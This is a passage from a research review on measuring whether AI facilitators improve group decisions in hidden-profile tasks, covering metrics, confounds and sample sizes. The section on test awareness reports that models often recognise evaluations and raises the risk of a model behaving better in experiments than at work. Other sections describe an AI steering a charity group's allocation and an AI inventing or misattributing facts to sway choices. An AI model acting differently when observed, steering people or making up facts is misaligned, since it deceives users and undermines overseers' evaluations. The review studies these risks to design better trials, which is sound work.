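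Newer models also often fail at a related skill, knowing who needs which fact. In *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026), 33 models had to give each of several agents exactly the information its job required. On average, they passed 17.2% of the time.

### The same facilitator with people and with agents

*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) directly compares simulated groups with human ones. It reconstructs the city experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, in which an AI facilitator led groups of five people to mention more facts without improving their decisions. One language model played all five members, and GPT-4o again played the facilitator. The table shows how many more of the 30 facts groups mentioned with the facilitator than without it.

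| Group members | Extra facts with the facilitator | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.9 | 1.3 to 4.5 |
| Sonnet agents (Anthropic) | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Qwen agents (Alibaba) | 1.4 | 0.4 to 2.3 |

Both simulations correctly predicted that the facilitator would bring out more facts, but the effect was much smaller than in the human result. Chance could explain this difference for Qwen, but not easily for Sonnet.

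Without a facilitator, the Sonnet agents already mentioned 27.2 of the 30 facts on average, so a facilitator could have added at most 2.8. The agents in HiddenBench, by contrast, left out most of what only they knew. Agents can therefore share far more or far less than people do, depending on the model, the task and the prompt.

The human experiment also limits how precisely anyone can check a simulation. With 70 groups in each condition, the human effect has a standard error of 0.81 facts. Even a simulation with no error of its own would fail any test that required it to match the human effect to within less than 1.33 facts, which is almost half the effect. A small human study therefore can't show that a simulation is accurate, even if the two averages agree.

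This comparison is of the number of facts mentioned, and comparing decisions would be a harder test. If simulated groups used the extra facts to make better choices, the simulation would have predicted a benefit that people did not get.

The professor experiment by Córdova and colleagues would make a useful second test, because its human groups did reach correct unanimous decisions more often with AI. Agents that knew the scoring rule might count the ratings correctly without help, so the facilitator's running totals would help them little. To reproduce the result for the right reasons, simulated groups would also have to split their votes about as often as the human groups did without AI, and reach agreement more often when they had AI.

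### What a simulated test can screen for

Simulated groups are most useful for finding facilitators that don't work. If a facilitator keeps interrupting, asks for facts already in the chat or overlooks a silent member, its designers can find out without recruiting anyone. They can also compare many wordings of a request for missing facts and test the best few with human groups.

AI agents can stand in for human group members only if they leave out roughly as many facts as people do. Researchers should measure this before they add the facilitator, since a group that already mentions 27 of 30 facts can't show much improvement. They should also use several models as members, because the same request can help one model and not another.

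Simulated members may be too easy to talk to as well. *Focus Agent*, a 2024 study of an AI moderator, found that the moderator coped well with AI participants but had trouble recognising when people had answered its questions, because they used colloquial language and incomplete sentences. Current models probably handle this better, but a reply like "same as what Z said, plus the noise thing" is still harder to log as a fact than the tidy sentence an agent would write.

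A poor result for a summarising facilitator in a simulation with AI agents is weak evidence that it would not help people. The secretary's summaries appeared to make GPT-4.1 groups worse, yet human groups in the professor experiment did better with an AI that mostly sent summaries. People may need summaries more because they lose track of a conversation, while an agent can reread every message.

Researchers could make agents more stubborn by telling them to defend their first choice, but the result would then depend on how stubborn the researchers chose to make them. The researchers could adjust the prompt until agents without a facilitator matched human decisions on one task, then check whether agents given the same prompt showed the same facilitator effect as human groups on another task where the human results are known. Until a simulation passes a check like that, only human groups can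 show how much a facilitator improves decisions.

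## Which measures separate better-informed decisions from more talk?

Teams that communicate more openly tend to perform better, but sharing what only one member knows has a stronger link to performance. In *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009) combined 72 studies of about 4,800 groups and separated two behaviors that researchers had both called information sharing. "Uniqueness" is how much members share information that the others lack. "Openness" is how much they communicate about the task in general, regardless of who already knows the information. Uniqueness had a correlation of 0.50 with team performance, compared with 0.32 for openness. Uniqueness could therefore account for 25% of the variation in performance and openness for about 10%, based on the squares of those correlations.

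Openness was more closely related than uniqueness to cohesion, the sense of belonging together as a team (0.31 versus 0.11). An AI facilitator that gets people talking may therefore leave them feeling like a better team without making them much better informed.

The difference between the two correlations is uncertain. The openness studies relied more on established teams and on members' own ratings of how well they communicated. In unstructured discussions, which most resemble ordinary meetings, the correlations were almost the same (0.34 for uniqueness and 0.37 for openness). Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also found that groups shared more when more of their members could have reached the right answer alone (a correlation of 0.52, though from only four results). So part of the link between sharing and performance may come from who was in the group.

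### Counting talk and counting facts

Suppose two groups work on the X, Y and Z task from the start of the report, one on Monday and one on Tuesday. Seven facts favour A, six of them unshared, and four shared facts favour B.

On Monday, X mentions b1, b2 and a2, and Y mentions b3, b4 and a1. Four more messages repeat facts for B, and Z twice writes "agreed". On Tuesday, X mentions a2 and b1, Y mentions a4 and a5, and Z mentions a6 and b2. One message repeats a4, and another just expresses agreement.

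| Measure | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 12 | 8 |
| Coverage of all facts | 6 of 11 (55%) | 6 of 11 (55%) |
| Coverage of unshared facts | 1 of 6 (17%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Facts per message | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Repeated mentions of shared facts | 4 | 0 |
| Fewest new facts from any member | 0 | 2 |
| Surfaced-facts choice | B, by 4 to 2 | A, by 4 to 2 |

Message and word counts show whether people took part, but small talk raises them as easily as evidence does. Larger groups usually talk longer, yet according to Sharika and colleagues, they don't necessarily discuss a greater share of their unshared facts or make better decisions.

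Coverage is the same on both days, although only the Tuesday group heard enough to choose A. A group can raise its coverage by reading out facts that everyone already has, or by being more specific. Córdova and colleagues found that, after adjusting for how much groups talked, those with a shared AI facilitator made 35% fewer vague remarks, such as that a candidate had many exceptional qualities. If someone lists three attributes instead, coverage goes up by three, even if the others learn little more than they would have from the vague remark.

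Coverage of unshared facts is a better guide, but it still treats every unshared fact as equally useful, so a facilitator could raise it by several facts without bringing out any that affect the decision. In the city experiment, Alsobay and colleagues gave 15 of the 30 facts to one member each. Only seven of those 15 affect whether the best city beats the decoy: five good points about the best city and two bad points about the decoy. Four of the others are neutral, such as a renowned pastry bakery, and four concern the third city. If a group mentions everything except the seven, the decoy leads by four points to one. Each of the seven closes the gap by one point, so the group needs at least four of them to put the best city ahead.

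**Facts per message** helps to check whether a group mentioned more facts only because it talked more. The AI in the city experiment raised this measure by 0.067, or about one extra fact in every 15 messages. The measure can also rise because people put several facts in one message or stop discussing what the facts mean, so a group that pasted its notes into the chat and then voted would score very well.

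The smallest individual contribution is the number of new facts added by the member who added fewest. It can reveal a silent member whom a group total would hide. The AI raised this minimum by 0.41 facts. But a fact counts as new if nobody has mentioned it yet, so the first person to read out a shared fact gets credit, and a later speaker with nothing left to add gets none. Three of the five members in the city task held all 15 unshared facts. The other two could contribute only facts that somebody else also had, so the measure overstates the value of getting them to speak. A better version would calculate the share of their own unshared facts that each member disclosed and report the lowest, leaving out members who had none.

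### Repetition

Fiedler and colleagues showed that repetition can change a decision without adding evidence. In the professor experiment, Córdova and colleagues counted every mention of a shared attribute after the first. The raw counts did not differ clearly between groups with and without AI. Longer discussions that cover more attributes offer more chances for repetition, so the researchers adjusted for the number of messages and of different attributes. After this adjustment, repetition was lower by about half with a private AI. It was 38% lower with a shared AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

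Once the analysis adjusts for how much people write and how many attributes they cover, random assignment no longer fully protects the comparison from bias. An AI facilitator may itself change both quantities, so groups that match on them may differ in other ways.

The counts also left out the AI's messages, including summaries that repeated facts by design, so they may understate how often members saw shared facts. Researchers should include the AI's messages when they measure repetition. They should also count shared and unshared facts separately, because a second mention of a6 may help a group that ignored it the first time.

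Some researchers instead measure what share of the discussion was about unshared facts. In *The Neuropeptide Oxytocin Enhances Information Sharing and Group Decision Making Quality*, groups with a higher share were better at identifying a suspect. But across many experiments, this share predicts decisions less well than coverage of unshared facts. One reason may be that a group can raise the share by leaving out shared facts. If X mentions a2 and the group then votes, unshared facts make up 100% of the discussion, even though five of the six unshared facts are never mentioned.

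### Accuracy and the recovered share

Accuracy is the most important outcome, and researchers can define it in at least three ways: the share of members who choose the best option, the share of groups in which a majority does, or the share of groups in which everyone does. The choice of definition can change the result. When Li and colleagues told AI agents to be very conflictual, 25.8% of individual votes were correct, but no group had a correct majority. In the professor experiment described earlier, the benefit of AI also depends on whether a group needs two or three correct votes to count as correct.

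Accuracy is also an imprecise measure, because each group supplies a single right or wrong answer. Alsobay and colleagues chose coverage as their main measure before the experiment and recruited enough groups to have a 70% chance of detecting a rise of two facts. The 70% figure does not apply to detecting a modest improvement in decisions. A team that wants to know whether an AI facilitator improves decisions has to base its sample size on decision accuracy.

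A rise in accuracy is easier to interpret when we know how much room there was to improve. Let *before* be accuracy before discussion, *after* be accuracy after it, and *full* be accuracy when every member has all the facts. The most that pooling facts should add is full − before, and discussion actually added after − before. Dividing one by the other gives the recovered share:

recovered share = (after − before) / (full − before)

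A value of 0 means that discussion did not help, and 1 means that it did as much good as giving everyone the facts. The value is negative if discussion made choices worse. On the three tasks that Li and colleagues gave to both people and GPT-4.1 agents, the formula produces the shares of 54% and 31% given earlier:

- **People:** (0.385 − 0.125) / (0.604 − 0.125) = 0.260 / 0.479 = 0.54
- **GPT-4.1 agents:** (0.233 − 0.008) / (0.733 − 0.008) = 0.225 / 0.725 = 0.31

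Li and colleagues use the same ratio, without naming it, to identify models that reason well in groups. A model qualifies if its ratio is above 0.4 and its accuracy with full information is above 80%. Gemini 2.5 Pro qualifies, with a recovered share of 0.59. People would meet only the first requirement.

Both calculations use the accuracy of individuals who had not yet talked as the ceiling, so they count improvements that talking would have produced anyway as effects of information sharing. The fair ceiling is the accuracy of fully informed groups after they have talked for the same length of time under the same rules.

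For GPT-4.1, the forced disclosure test comes close to measuring how accurate fully informed groups are after discussion. Accuracy in that test was 96.7%, and using this figure as the ceiling lowers the recovered share from 0.31 to 0.23. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for people on these tasks. If fully informed human groups reached 75% after talking, their recovered share would fall from 0.54 to 0.42.

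Researchers can measure a facilitator's effect by subtracting the recovered share without it from the recovered share with it. If a facilitator raised the accuracy of the human groups from 38.5% to 50%, their recovered share would go from 0.54 to 0.78, a gain of 0.24. The recovered share becomes unreliable when accuracy with full information is close to accuracy before discussion. If these were 30% and 25%, a rise of three points would count as 60% of the gap, so researchers should always report the three accuracies used to calculate the share as well.

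### Facts not mentioned and facts not used

The recovered share shows how much of the gap remains but not why. For that, researchers can compare what a group chose with what its mentioned facts favoured (the surfaced-facts choice), as Alsobay and colleagues did in the city experiment. The shortfall from a perfect score then splits into two parts:

100% − chose best = (100% − facts favoured best) + (facts favoured best − chose best)

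The first bracket is the loss from facts that groups did not mention, and the second is the loss from facts they mentioned but did not use.

| | No facilitator | Opening message | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned facts favoured the best city | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Group chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |
| Loss from facts not mentioned | 40 points | 52 points | 53 points | 37 points |
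| Loss from facts not used | 29 points | 27 points | 17 points | 40 points |

With the AI facilitator, slightly more than half of the shortfall came from groups not using facts they had heard. Drawing out more facts would not have recovered that part. Groups with AI may also have used their facts worst, but chance could explain the differences between conditions in the table.

The last row gives net figures. Some groups chose the best city even though the facts they mentioned favoured another, and those successes offset some of the failures. In the AI condition, the proportion of groups that heard enough and still chose wrongly could be between 40% and 63%. Researchers could remove this uncertainty by reporting how many groups fall into each of four categories, based on whether the mentioned facts favoured the best option and whether the group chose it.

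The split also depends on several assumptions:

- Every fact carries the same weight, and members see it as good, bad or neutral just as the researchers intended.
- Members read every message and know only what the group has mentioned. In reality, each also has a sheet of facts that may never come up, which is why Córdova and colleagues combined each member's sheet with the discussion.
- A lead of one point should settle the matter as firmly as a lead of six.
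- The coders correctly identified which facts people mentioned.

If members reasonably disagree with the scoring rule, the split counts their disagreement as a failure to use facts. A full-information condition would show how often this happens, but the city experiment did not have one.

The researchers' statistical model gives a rough substitute. An extra point for the best city multiplies its odds of beating the decoy by about 1.5, and an extra point for the decoy cuts them by about half. The model predicts that a group that mentioned all 30 facts would have a 67% chance of choosing the best city, so about a third of such groups would still fail. Few groups mentioned nearly all the facts, so this estimate extrapolates beyond most of the data, and the model describes only a correlation.

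### Scoring beliefs instead of votes

A vote doesn't show how sure people are. If a discussion raises the chance a member gives the best option from 10% to 45%, it has informed them, but their vote may stay the same. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) developed a way to score probabilities for groups of AI agents and trace errors to their source. To trace an error, they ask whether the messages could carry the necessary information (sufficiency), whether agents sent the relevant evidence (selection) and whether the recipient used it correctly (utilisation).

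In their example of a sufficiency problem, one agent knows which of two equally common connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. If each reports the probability that the two match, both will correctly say 50%, and nobody learns anything. If they report the types instead, they can tell whether the two match.

Chu and Shen measure the difference with log loss, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability that someone gave to the answer that turned out to be true. The loss is 0.11 if p is 90%, 0.69 if it is 50% and 4.6 if it is 1%, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. In the connector example, the lowest possible loss is 0.69 when the agents exchange probability reports and 0 when they exchange the types. The whole 0.69 comes from what the agents exchange, however accurate they are.

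Probabilities are sometimes enough. When each member's private evidence is independent of the others' once we know the true answer, this formula gives the correct combined belief for n members:

combined log-odds = sum of members' log-odds − (n − 1) × log-odds from the shared evidence alone

The subtraction is necessary because every member has already counted the shared evidence. The formula solves the hidden profile for X, Y and Z. Suppose every fact shifts the log-odds by one step, up for A and down for B. Each member has three facts for A and four for B, so each member's log-odds are −1. The shared facts alone, one for A and four for B, give −3. The combined log-odds are (−1 − 1 − 1) − 2 × (−3) = +3, which matches the true lead of seven facts to four. A simple average of the members' log-odds would be −1, which favors B, the decoy.

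People are unlikely to report their beliefs that precisely, and the formula fails when facts matter only in combination. In the evacuation task, the river's height and the dam's release together rule out the bridge, just as the two connector types together determine the order. In a more detailed version of the connector task, Chu and Shen found that combining probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while passing on the facts gave all 60. An AI facilitator that polls members on their confidence would have the same limitation, so it should also ask for their reasons.

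Failures to select the right information and failures to use it need different tests. In a lookup task, one agent held a table of up to 64 entries and another knew which entry mattered. With a tight limit on message length, the final answer was right in 74 of 100 cases when the first agent sent whatever fitted, and in all 100 when the second agent first asked for the entry. In a harder version with 1,024 entries, the answering model received the full table but was right in only 22 of 25 cases, compared with all 25 when the researchers let it reason for longer. The model had all the evidence both times, so the three errors came from how it used that evidence.

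### Could this score a human group?

Researchers could score people the same way on a task where every combination of facts has a known probability. Chu and Shen use a machine that is equally likely to be faulty or sound. Everybody sees a shared inspection that is right 75% of the time, and three agents each have a private sensor reading that is right 70% of the time. Suppose three technicians hold the readings, a manager sees only the inspection, and all the evidence points to a fault. Only one technician reports their reading, and the manager then puts the chance of a fault at 60%.

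| Source of the probability | Chance of a fault | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer from all the evidence | 97.4% | 0.12 |
| Exact answer from the inspection and the one reading mentioned | 87.5% | 0.18 |
| Manager's stated belief | 60% | 0.52 |

The best possible loss is not zero, because there is still a 2.6% chance that the machine is sound. Of the avoidable loss, 0.06 comes from the two readings that nobody mentioned and 0.34 from the manager underweighting the evidence. This is the same split as in the city experiment, but it accounts for how strong the evidence was and how far the manager's belief moved.

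An ordinary hidden profile task has no exact correct probability for a member who knows only some of the facts, because the experimenter arranged the facts to mislead instead of drawing them at random, and members don't know that. Member X may be reasonable to give option B a 70% chance before the meeting. Researchers can still score how much probability each person gives to the best option before and after discussion, but they can't treat a poor score before discussion as a mistake.

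People also like round numbers, and anyone who gives the true answer a 0% chance has an infinite log loss. Chu and Shen treat such answers as one in a million, which gives a loss of 13.8, enough for one overconfident person to dominate a group's average. A squared-error score would be safer for people, since its maximum is 1.

### How reliably can coders count facts?

Almost all these measures depend on someone deciding which facts a message contains. Córdova and colleagues coded 3,655 messages by hand and had two people independently code 22% of the transcripts. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that would occur by chance:

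kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders each label 10% of messages as expressing consensus, they would agree on 82% of messages by chance, so actual agreement on 94% gives a kappa of only 0.67. In the professor experiment, kappa was 0.79 for messages that gave specific information and 0.66 for messages that agreed on a candidate. Coders were least consistent on the second type, which increased most with AI. Random disagreement usually makes a real difference look smaller. Bias is a bigger worry, because coders who can see an AI's messages in the transcript know which condition they are coding and may lean towards the result they expect.

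Language models can code far more text than people can. Alsobay and colleagues had GPT-4o find the facts in every discussion and checked its coding against their own for 272 messages from five groups. The two codings matched exactly on 95% of the messages, but 177 of the 272 contained no facts. Among the 95 that did, the codings matched on 81, or 85%. In all 14 mismatches, GPT-4o missed a fact that someone had only implied.

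These errors could bias a comparison if people write differently when an AI is present. Suppose groups with and without AI both mention 20 facts, but the groups with AI state them more explicitly because the AI asks direct questions. If the coding model misses 5% of their facts and 10% of the other groups' facts, it will count 19 and 18, and the AI will appear to have drawn out an extra fact. Alsobay and colleagues think the errors probably affect all conditions alike. That is plausible, but five transcripts are too few to check it.

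They also tested the coding without more hand labelling. The facilitators had no facts of their own, so any fact in a facilitator's message should have appeared earlier in the chat. Only 2 of 1,133 facilitator messages broke this rule. The test would not detect an implied fact that the coding model missed and no facilitator repeated. So researchers still need to hand-code a sample from each condition, preferably with the AI's messages hidden.

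### A proposed set of measures

No experiment described so far has reported all of the following measures together. The set is a new proposal, not an established standard.

1. **Decision accuracy** as the main outcome, by individual votes, majority and unanimity, with the recovered share calculated against fully informed groups that have also talked.
2. **Coverage of decisive unshared facts**, meaning those that affect whether the best option beats the decoy, alongside coverage of shared facts.
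3. The **surfaced-facts choice** set against the actual choice, with the number of groups in each of the four categories.
4. **Private beliefs after discussion**, as the probability that each member gives to every option.
5. **Repetition** of shared and unshared facts, including repetition by the AI.

Researchers should report message counts, speaking time and satisfaction to describe the meeting, but should not treat a rise in any of them as evidence that the group knew more. A team that can use only two measures should choose accuracy and the surfaced-facts choice.

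## How could an AI score well without helping?

In a hidden profile task, the option a group likes first is usually the wrong one. An AI can therefore raise accuracy just by arguing against the early favourite, even if nobody learns a new fact. An AI could also score well because it already knows the task, happens to lean towards the right option, or makes up a persuasive reason for it. Researchers can guard against each of these problems, but most of the controls below are proposals that the two largest facilitator trials did not use.

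### Opposing the early favourite

Suppose everyone in a group prefers the decoy out of three options. If an AI talks them out of it and they pick one of the other two at random, they will be right half the time, compared with 31% for unassisted groups in the city experiment. With only two options, a group talked out of the decoy would always pick the right one.

It stops working if the early favourite is sometimes right. The table shows the expected accuracy with three options.

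| What the group does | Early favourite wrong | Early favourite right | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its early favourite | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Picks at random | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Drops its favourite and picks at random from the rest | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Pools and weighs every fact correctly | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first control is to give groups in every condition a mix of both kinds of task. Researchers can use the same options and facts for both and change only how they divide the facts. For instance, X, Y and Z could each start with three facts for A and two for B. A facilitator that receives only the chat could not identify the kind of task in advance. Thürmer and colleagues included a task of this kind in their test of if-then plans, but neither large facilitator trial did.

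Researchers should report results for the two kinds of task separately, because an average would not show the facilitator's effect on each. Unassisted groups will get nearly all the easy tasks right, so those tasks mainly show whether the facilitator does harm. If 95% of unassisted groups succeed, about 49 groups per condition would be enough to detect a fall to 75% with a facilitator.

The shortcut probably explains little of the gain in the professor experiment. Córdova and colleagues told their AI to name a rival to the group's current choice and give "strong reasons" for it, but each member's sheet favoured a different candidate. A group could therefore settle early on the right candidate, and the AI would then have argued against that choice. Counting how often this happened, and how often the group changed its mind, would show whether the objections did any harm.

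The shortcut is a bigger concern for HiddenBench, because Li and colleagues kept a computer-written task only if agents were usually wrong before discussion. Consilience, the program that steers AI agents, treats agreement as premature if the group's average confidence in one option is above 70%, the last message added little evidence and the discussion is still in its early rounds. On HiddenBench, challenging that kind of agreement is likely to help whatever the agents have said. But Babu and colleagues found that removing challenges lowered accuracy only modestly, so most of the improvement must have come from something else. Running Consilience on tasks where the early favourite is right would show how often it leads a group to abandon a good decision.

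### Knowing the answer in advance

The task may have been in a model's training data. Li and colleagues released all of HiddenBench online, and five of its tasks come from published experiments, including the 1992 murder mystery. Alsobay and colleagues based their city task on a Columbia Business School exercise about hiring an airline executive, keeping its structure but writing new facts. They used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, before they posted their paper, so it can't have learned the answer from it. A newer model could have learned it from the paper, which prints all 30 facts, or from the 14,343 participant messages the researchers also released.

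The best protection is a new task in which a computer randomly chooses, for each group, which option gets the winning set of facts. No earlier text could then reveal the answer. Li and colleagues' program can produce new stories.

Researchers should also check whether the model can pick the best option without any of the facts, for example by giving it only the instructions and the names of the options. On 60 tasks with three options each, guessing would give about 20 correct answers, and 27 or more would be a warning sign. Imel and colleagues ran a similar check on HiddenBench, giving three models only the task and the options. The models were right 34% to 37% of the time, about what guessing among three options would give, so there was little sign that they had memorised the answers.

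A model that has never seen a task may still recognise its format and infer that the popular option is probably wrong. The 15 models that Li and colleagues tested apparently did not do this. Before discussion, when each agent had only the shared facts and its own unshared ones, the models were right only 8% to 22% of the time. A model that rejected the option its facts favoured should have scored higher. This evidence is limited, because the filter had removed tasks that GPT-4.1 agents often got right at this stage, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

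A newer model needs its own check. Researchers could show it a discussion of a task it hasn't seen, stopping when the group reveals its favourite, and ask which option is best. If people have mentioned only facts that support the favourite, a model that relies on those facts should usually choose it. A model that keeps choosing something else is probably guessing from the usual design of hidden profile tasks, in which the group's early favourite is the wrong answer.

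### Do models know when they are being tested?

Recent models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models read 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether the conversation was probably part of a benchmark. They measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones, and all three companies have since released newer models.

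These scores show what a model can do when someone asks it directly, which may be more than it does unprompted. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues also had no way to check whether the models answered honestly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by examining models' internal activity. In all six models, a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones.

A model can recognise a test without changing what it does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. It also cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

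The transcripts in *EvalDetectBench* were mostly short questions and coding sessions, so they don't show how often an AI facilitator would recognise a hidden profile experiment, but we shouldn't assume it wouldn't. The mix of tasks protects the accuracy score even if the model knows it is in an experiment, because knowing that doesn't reveal whether the early favourite is right. However, the mix doesn't protect against a model that facilitates more carefully in experiments than at work.

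### Steering the group

An AI with no facts of its own can still change what a group chooses. Parisi and colleagues found this in two charity experiments, which they presented in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. In total, 879 participants helped divide $7,200 among nine charities, three at a time. Participants divided the budget alone before and after each discussion, and groups that agreed more had more influence over where the money went.

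The first experiment had 68 groups and compared three models, all given the same short instruction to help the group reach a consensus. The second compared no AI with two styles of AI facilitation. Agreement rose by 7.1 points out of 100 without AI, 8.5 with the AI that mainly summarised and 7.1 with the AI that watched for problems, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Although participants preferred having a facilitator, they did not report feeling more heard. Parisi and colleagues asked about this after each round, and the average rating was 4.5 out of 5 without AI and 4.4 with either kind of AI. A trial that relied on overall preference would have counted the AI as a success.

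Meanwhile, the AI cut the share that went to one charity, the Global Fund for Women, by up to 5.5 percentage points. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and nine charities and two kinds of AI gave them 18 chances to find a difference. But for each kind of AI, a shift this large would arise by chance less than 0.1% of the time, so the result remains significant after a strict correction for 18 comparisons.

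One transcript from the first experiment shows how an AI can steer a group without offering an opinion. The group was discussing two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One person had suggested a split of 40%, 40% and 20%, while another wanted to give everything to the animal charities but was willing to change. The first person then said that an even split between the animal charities would be fine too. Gemini turned this into a formal proposal that gave the orphans nothing, and asked whether everyone was comfortable with it. It also invited arguments for a "smaller symbolic percentage" for the orphans, but by then the group only had to accept the plan in front of it.

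Steering like this could look like help on a hidden profile task. Both large trials used a single task in which the same option was best for every group. If a model slightly favoured the first name on a list, or one city's climate, its score would rise or fall for reasons unrelated to pooling facts. Randomly choosing the winning option for each group, as proposed above, would also fix this, because a fixed preference would then hurt as often as it helped. Researchers could look for steering directly by comparing how often the AI and the participants mention each option's good and bad points.

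### Inventing facts and raising agreement

A facilitator that argues for a neglected option may run out of true things to say. Córdova and colleagues told their AI not to make up ratings, but they also told it to give strong reasons for a rival candidate, even one the group had barely discussed. If the AI invented a strength, it could move the group from the decoy to the right answer, and the group would get credit for a choice based on a false belief.

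Crediting a fact to the wrong people can do similar damage. Suppose only Z mentions a6, but the AI writes that both Y and Z raised it. People give more weight to facts that others confirm, so the mistake could make the group more likely to choose A. The same mistake about a fact favoring B would make the group more likely to choose B, the decoy.

Alsobay and colleagues found only two facilitator messages that contained a fact nobody had yet mentioned. But they checked only for the task's 30 facts, so they would have missed an invented claim, such as one about a new stadium. A fuller check would compare every factual statement by the AI with the members' sheets and the earlier chat. Coders would mark each one as correct, attributed to the wrong person, or unsupported, and note which option it favoured. Researchers could then report accuracy with and without the groups that received a false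 statement before they decided. Removing those groups could bias the comparison, so the result for all groups should remain the main one.

An AI can also raise the score by getting members to agree, as one may have done in the professor experiment. Besides reporting majority votes, researchers could pay each member for their own correct vote instead of paying only when the whole group is right. Members would then have less reason to go along with a choice they doubted.

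### Which comparison groups does a trial need?

Comparing groups that have an AI facilitator with groups that have no facilitator shows whether the AI makes a difference, but not why. The table lists six useful comparisons and which of them the main experiments included.

| Comparison group | What it helps to show | City experiment | Professor experiment | Charity experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
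| No facilitator | The AI's total effect | 70 groups | 46 groups | Second experiment only |
| One-time reminder to share | Whether a single message would do as well | 71 groups | No | No |
| Messages of equal length without useful content | Whether pauses and interruptions matter | No | No | No |
| Trained human | Whether the AI matches a skilled person | Untrained only, 70 groups | No | No |
| Forced disclosure | What groups do once every fact is out | No | No | Not applicable |
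| Full information | The ceiling for the task | No | No | Not applicable |

The last two rows do not apply to the charity experiments because everyone had the same information. In the professor experiment, participants in every condition had to confirm they understood that others might hold different facts. This partly served as a reminder, but the experiment can't show what a reminder adds because no condition went without the confirmation.

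**Messages without useful content** would help separate the effect of what the AI writes from the effect of interrupting. In the city experiment, the AI posted about seven messages averaging 79 words, or roughly 550 words in ten minutes. Other groups could receive messages of the same length at the same times, but with general remarks about meetings that neither ask for facts nor repeat them. If those groups did better than groups without a facilitator, the pauses alone would be useful. If they did worse, the AI's messages would have to help enough to make up for the interruption.

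None of the experiments in the table used a trained human facilitator. Parisi and colleagues note that organisations rarely hire a facilitator for a five-minute meeting, so the realistic alternative to an AI is no facilitator. Comparing the two is fair for deciding whether to use an AI, but it doesn't show how well the AI facilitates. Alsobay and colleagues found that the middle half of 316 American facilitators charged between $1,500 and $3,000 a day. At 20 short sessions a day, 163 groups would take one facilitator nine days and cost about $13,500 to $27,000. Sharing the sessions among several facilitators would keep the result from depending on one person's skill.

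A program could force disclosure by posting every member's facts in the chat before the discussion starts. Li and colleagues did something similar with AI agents, but not with people. If groups with forced disclosure did no better than groups with an AI facilitator, better questions from the AI would be unlikely to help. The gap between forced disclosure and full information would show how much it hurts groups to start with a misleading set of facts.

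Trials should also report how many groups dropped out of each condition, because an AI that drove away struggling participants could appear to help. Alsobay and colleagues excluded seven groups from each of three conditions (no facilitator, a reminder, and an AI facilitator) and 15 from the condition with a human facilitator, so uneven dropout can't explain their result for the AI.

### How many groups are enough?

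Suppose 30% of groups succeed without help, and researchers want to detect a rise to 45%. They usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. If p and q are the two success rates and m is their average, the number of groups needed in each condition is approximately:

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² / (q − p)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% targets. With p = 0.30, q = 0.45 and m = 0.375, the top of the fraction is (1.34 + 0.57)², or about 3.65. Dividing by 0.15² gives 162.3, so each condition needs 163 groups. Smaller effects require many more groups, and detecting a rise from 30% to 35% would take almost 1,400 per condition.

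With about 70 groups per condition, the city experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 23 points and about a 45% chance of detecting a 15-point rise.

The null result is still informative because the groups with AI did nine points worse than the groups without it. Low power would be a better explanation if the AI groups had done slightly, but not significantly, better. If the AI really raised accuracy by 15 points, a result that bad would occur only about once in 500 experiments. The result is therefore strong evidence against a 15-point gain on that task with that facilitator, but a gain of about five points remains possible.

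The professor experiment was smaller still, with 46 groups per condition. Since 15 of the groups without AI were correct, either AI condition needed at least 25 correct groups for a statistically significant gain, a difference of 22 percentage points. A true gain of 10 or 15 points would therefore have been significant only if the experiment overestimated it. Combining the two AI conditions strengthened the evidence for some gain (p = 0.009), but the estimate of 24 points may well be too high.

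Some conditions in a trial need fewer than 163 groups. If full information raised accuracy from 30% to 80%, about 15 groups per condition would be enough to detect the difference, though 40 would give a more precise estimate of the ceiling. Researchers should also name one main comparison in advance. With five comparisons, each tested at a stricter 1% threshold, they would need 242 groups per condition to detect the same 15-point rise.

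A reasonable first trial would compare four conditions: an AI facilitator, no facilitator, a reminder, and messages without useful content. If each condition had 163 groups on hidden profile tasks and 49 on tasks where the early favourite is right, the trial would need 848 groups, or 4,240 people in groups of five. At the $3.75 per person that Alsobay and colleagues paid, participant payments would total $15,900, before recruitment fees and replacements for groups that drop out.

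## Do results carry over to real groups?

Even a trial with 848 groups would only show how an AI facilitator affects strangers who want the same outcome and have accurate information they are free to share. Real colleagues often have rival goals, keep confidences and get things wrong. Wittenbaum, Hollingshead and Botero objected in 2004 that hidden profile research assumes members cooperate and exchange information objectively, while people in real groups often decide what to reveal with their own interests in mind.

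The best question for an AI facilitator to ask depends on why a fact is missing. If Z forgot to mention a6, asking "What do you have that nobody has mentioned yet?" may prompt Z to share it. But Z can answer "nothing" if Z is withholding a6 because it would stop a project that Z's department wants.

### When members compete

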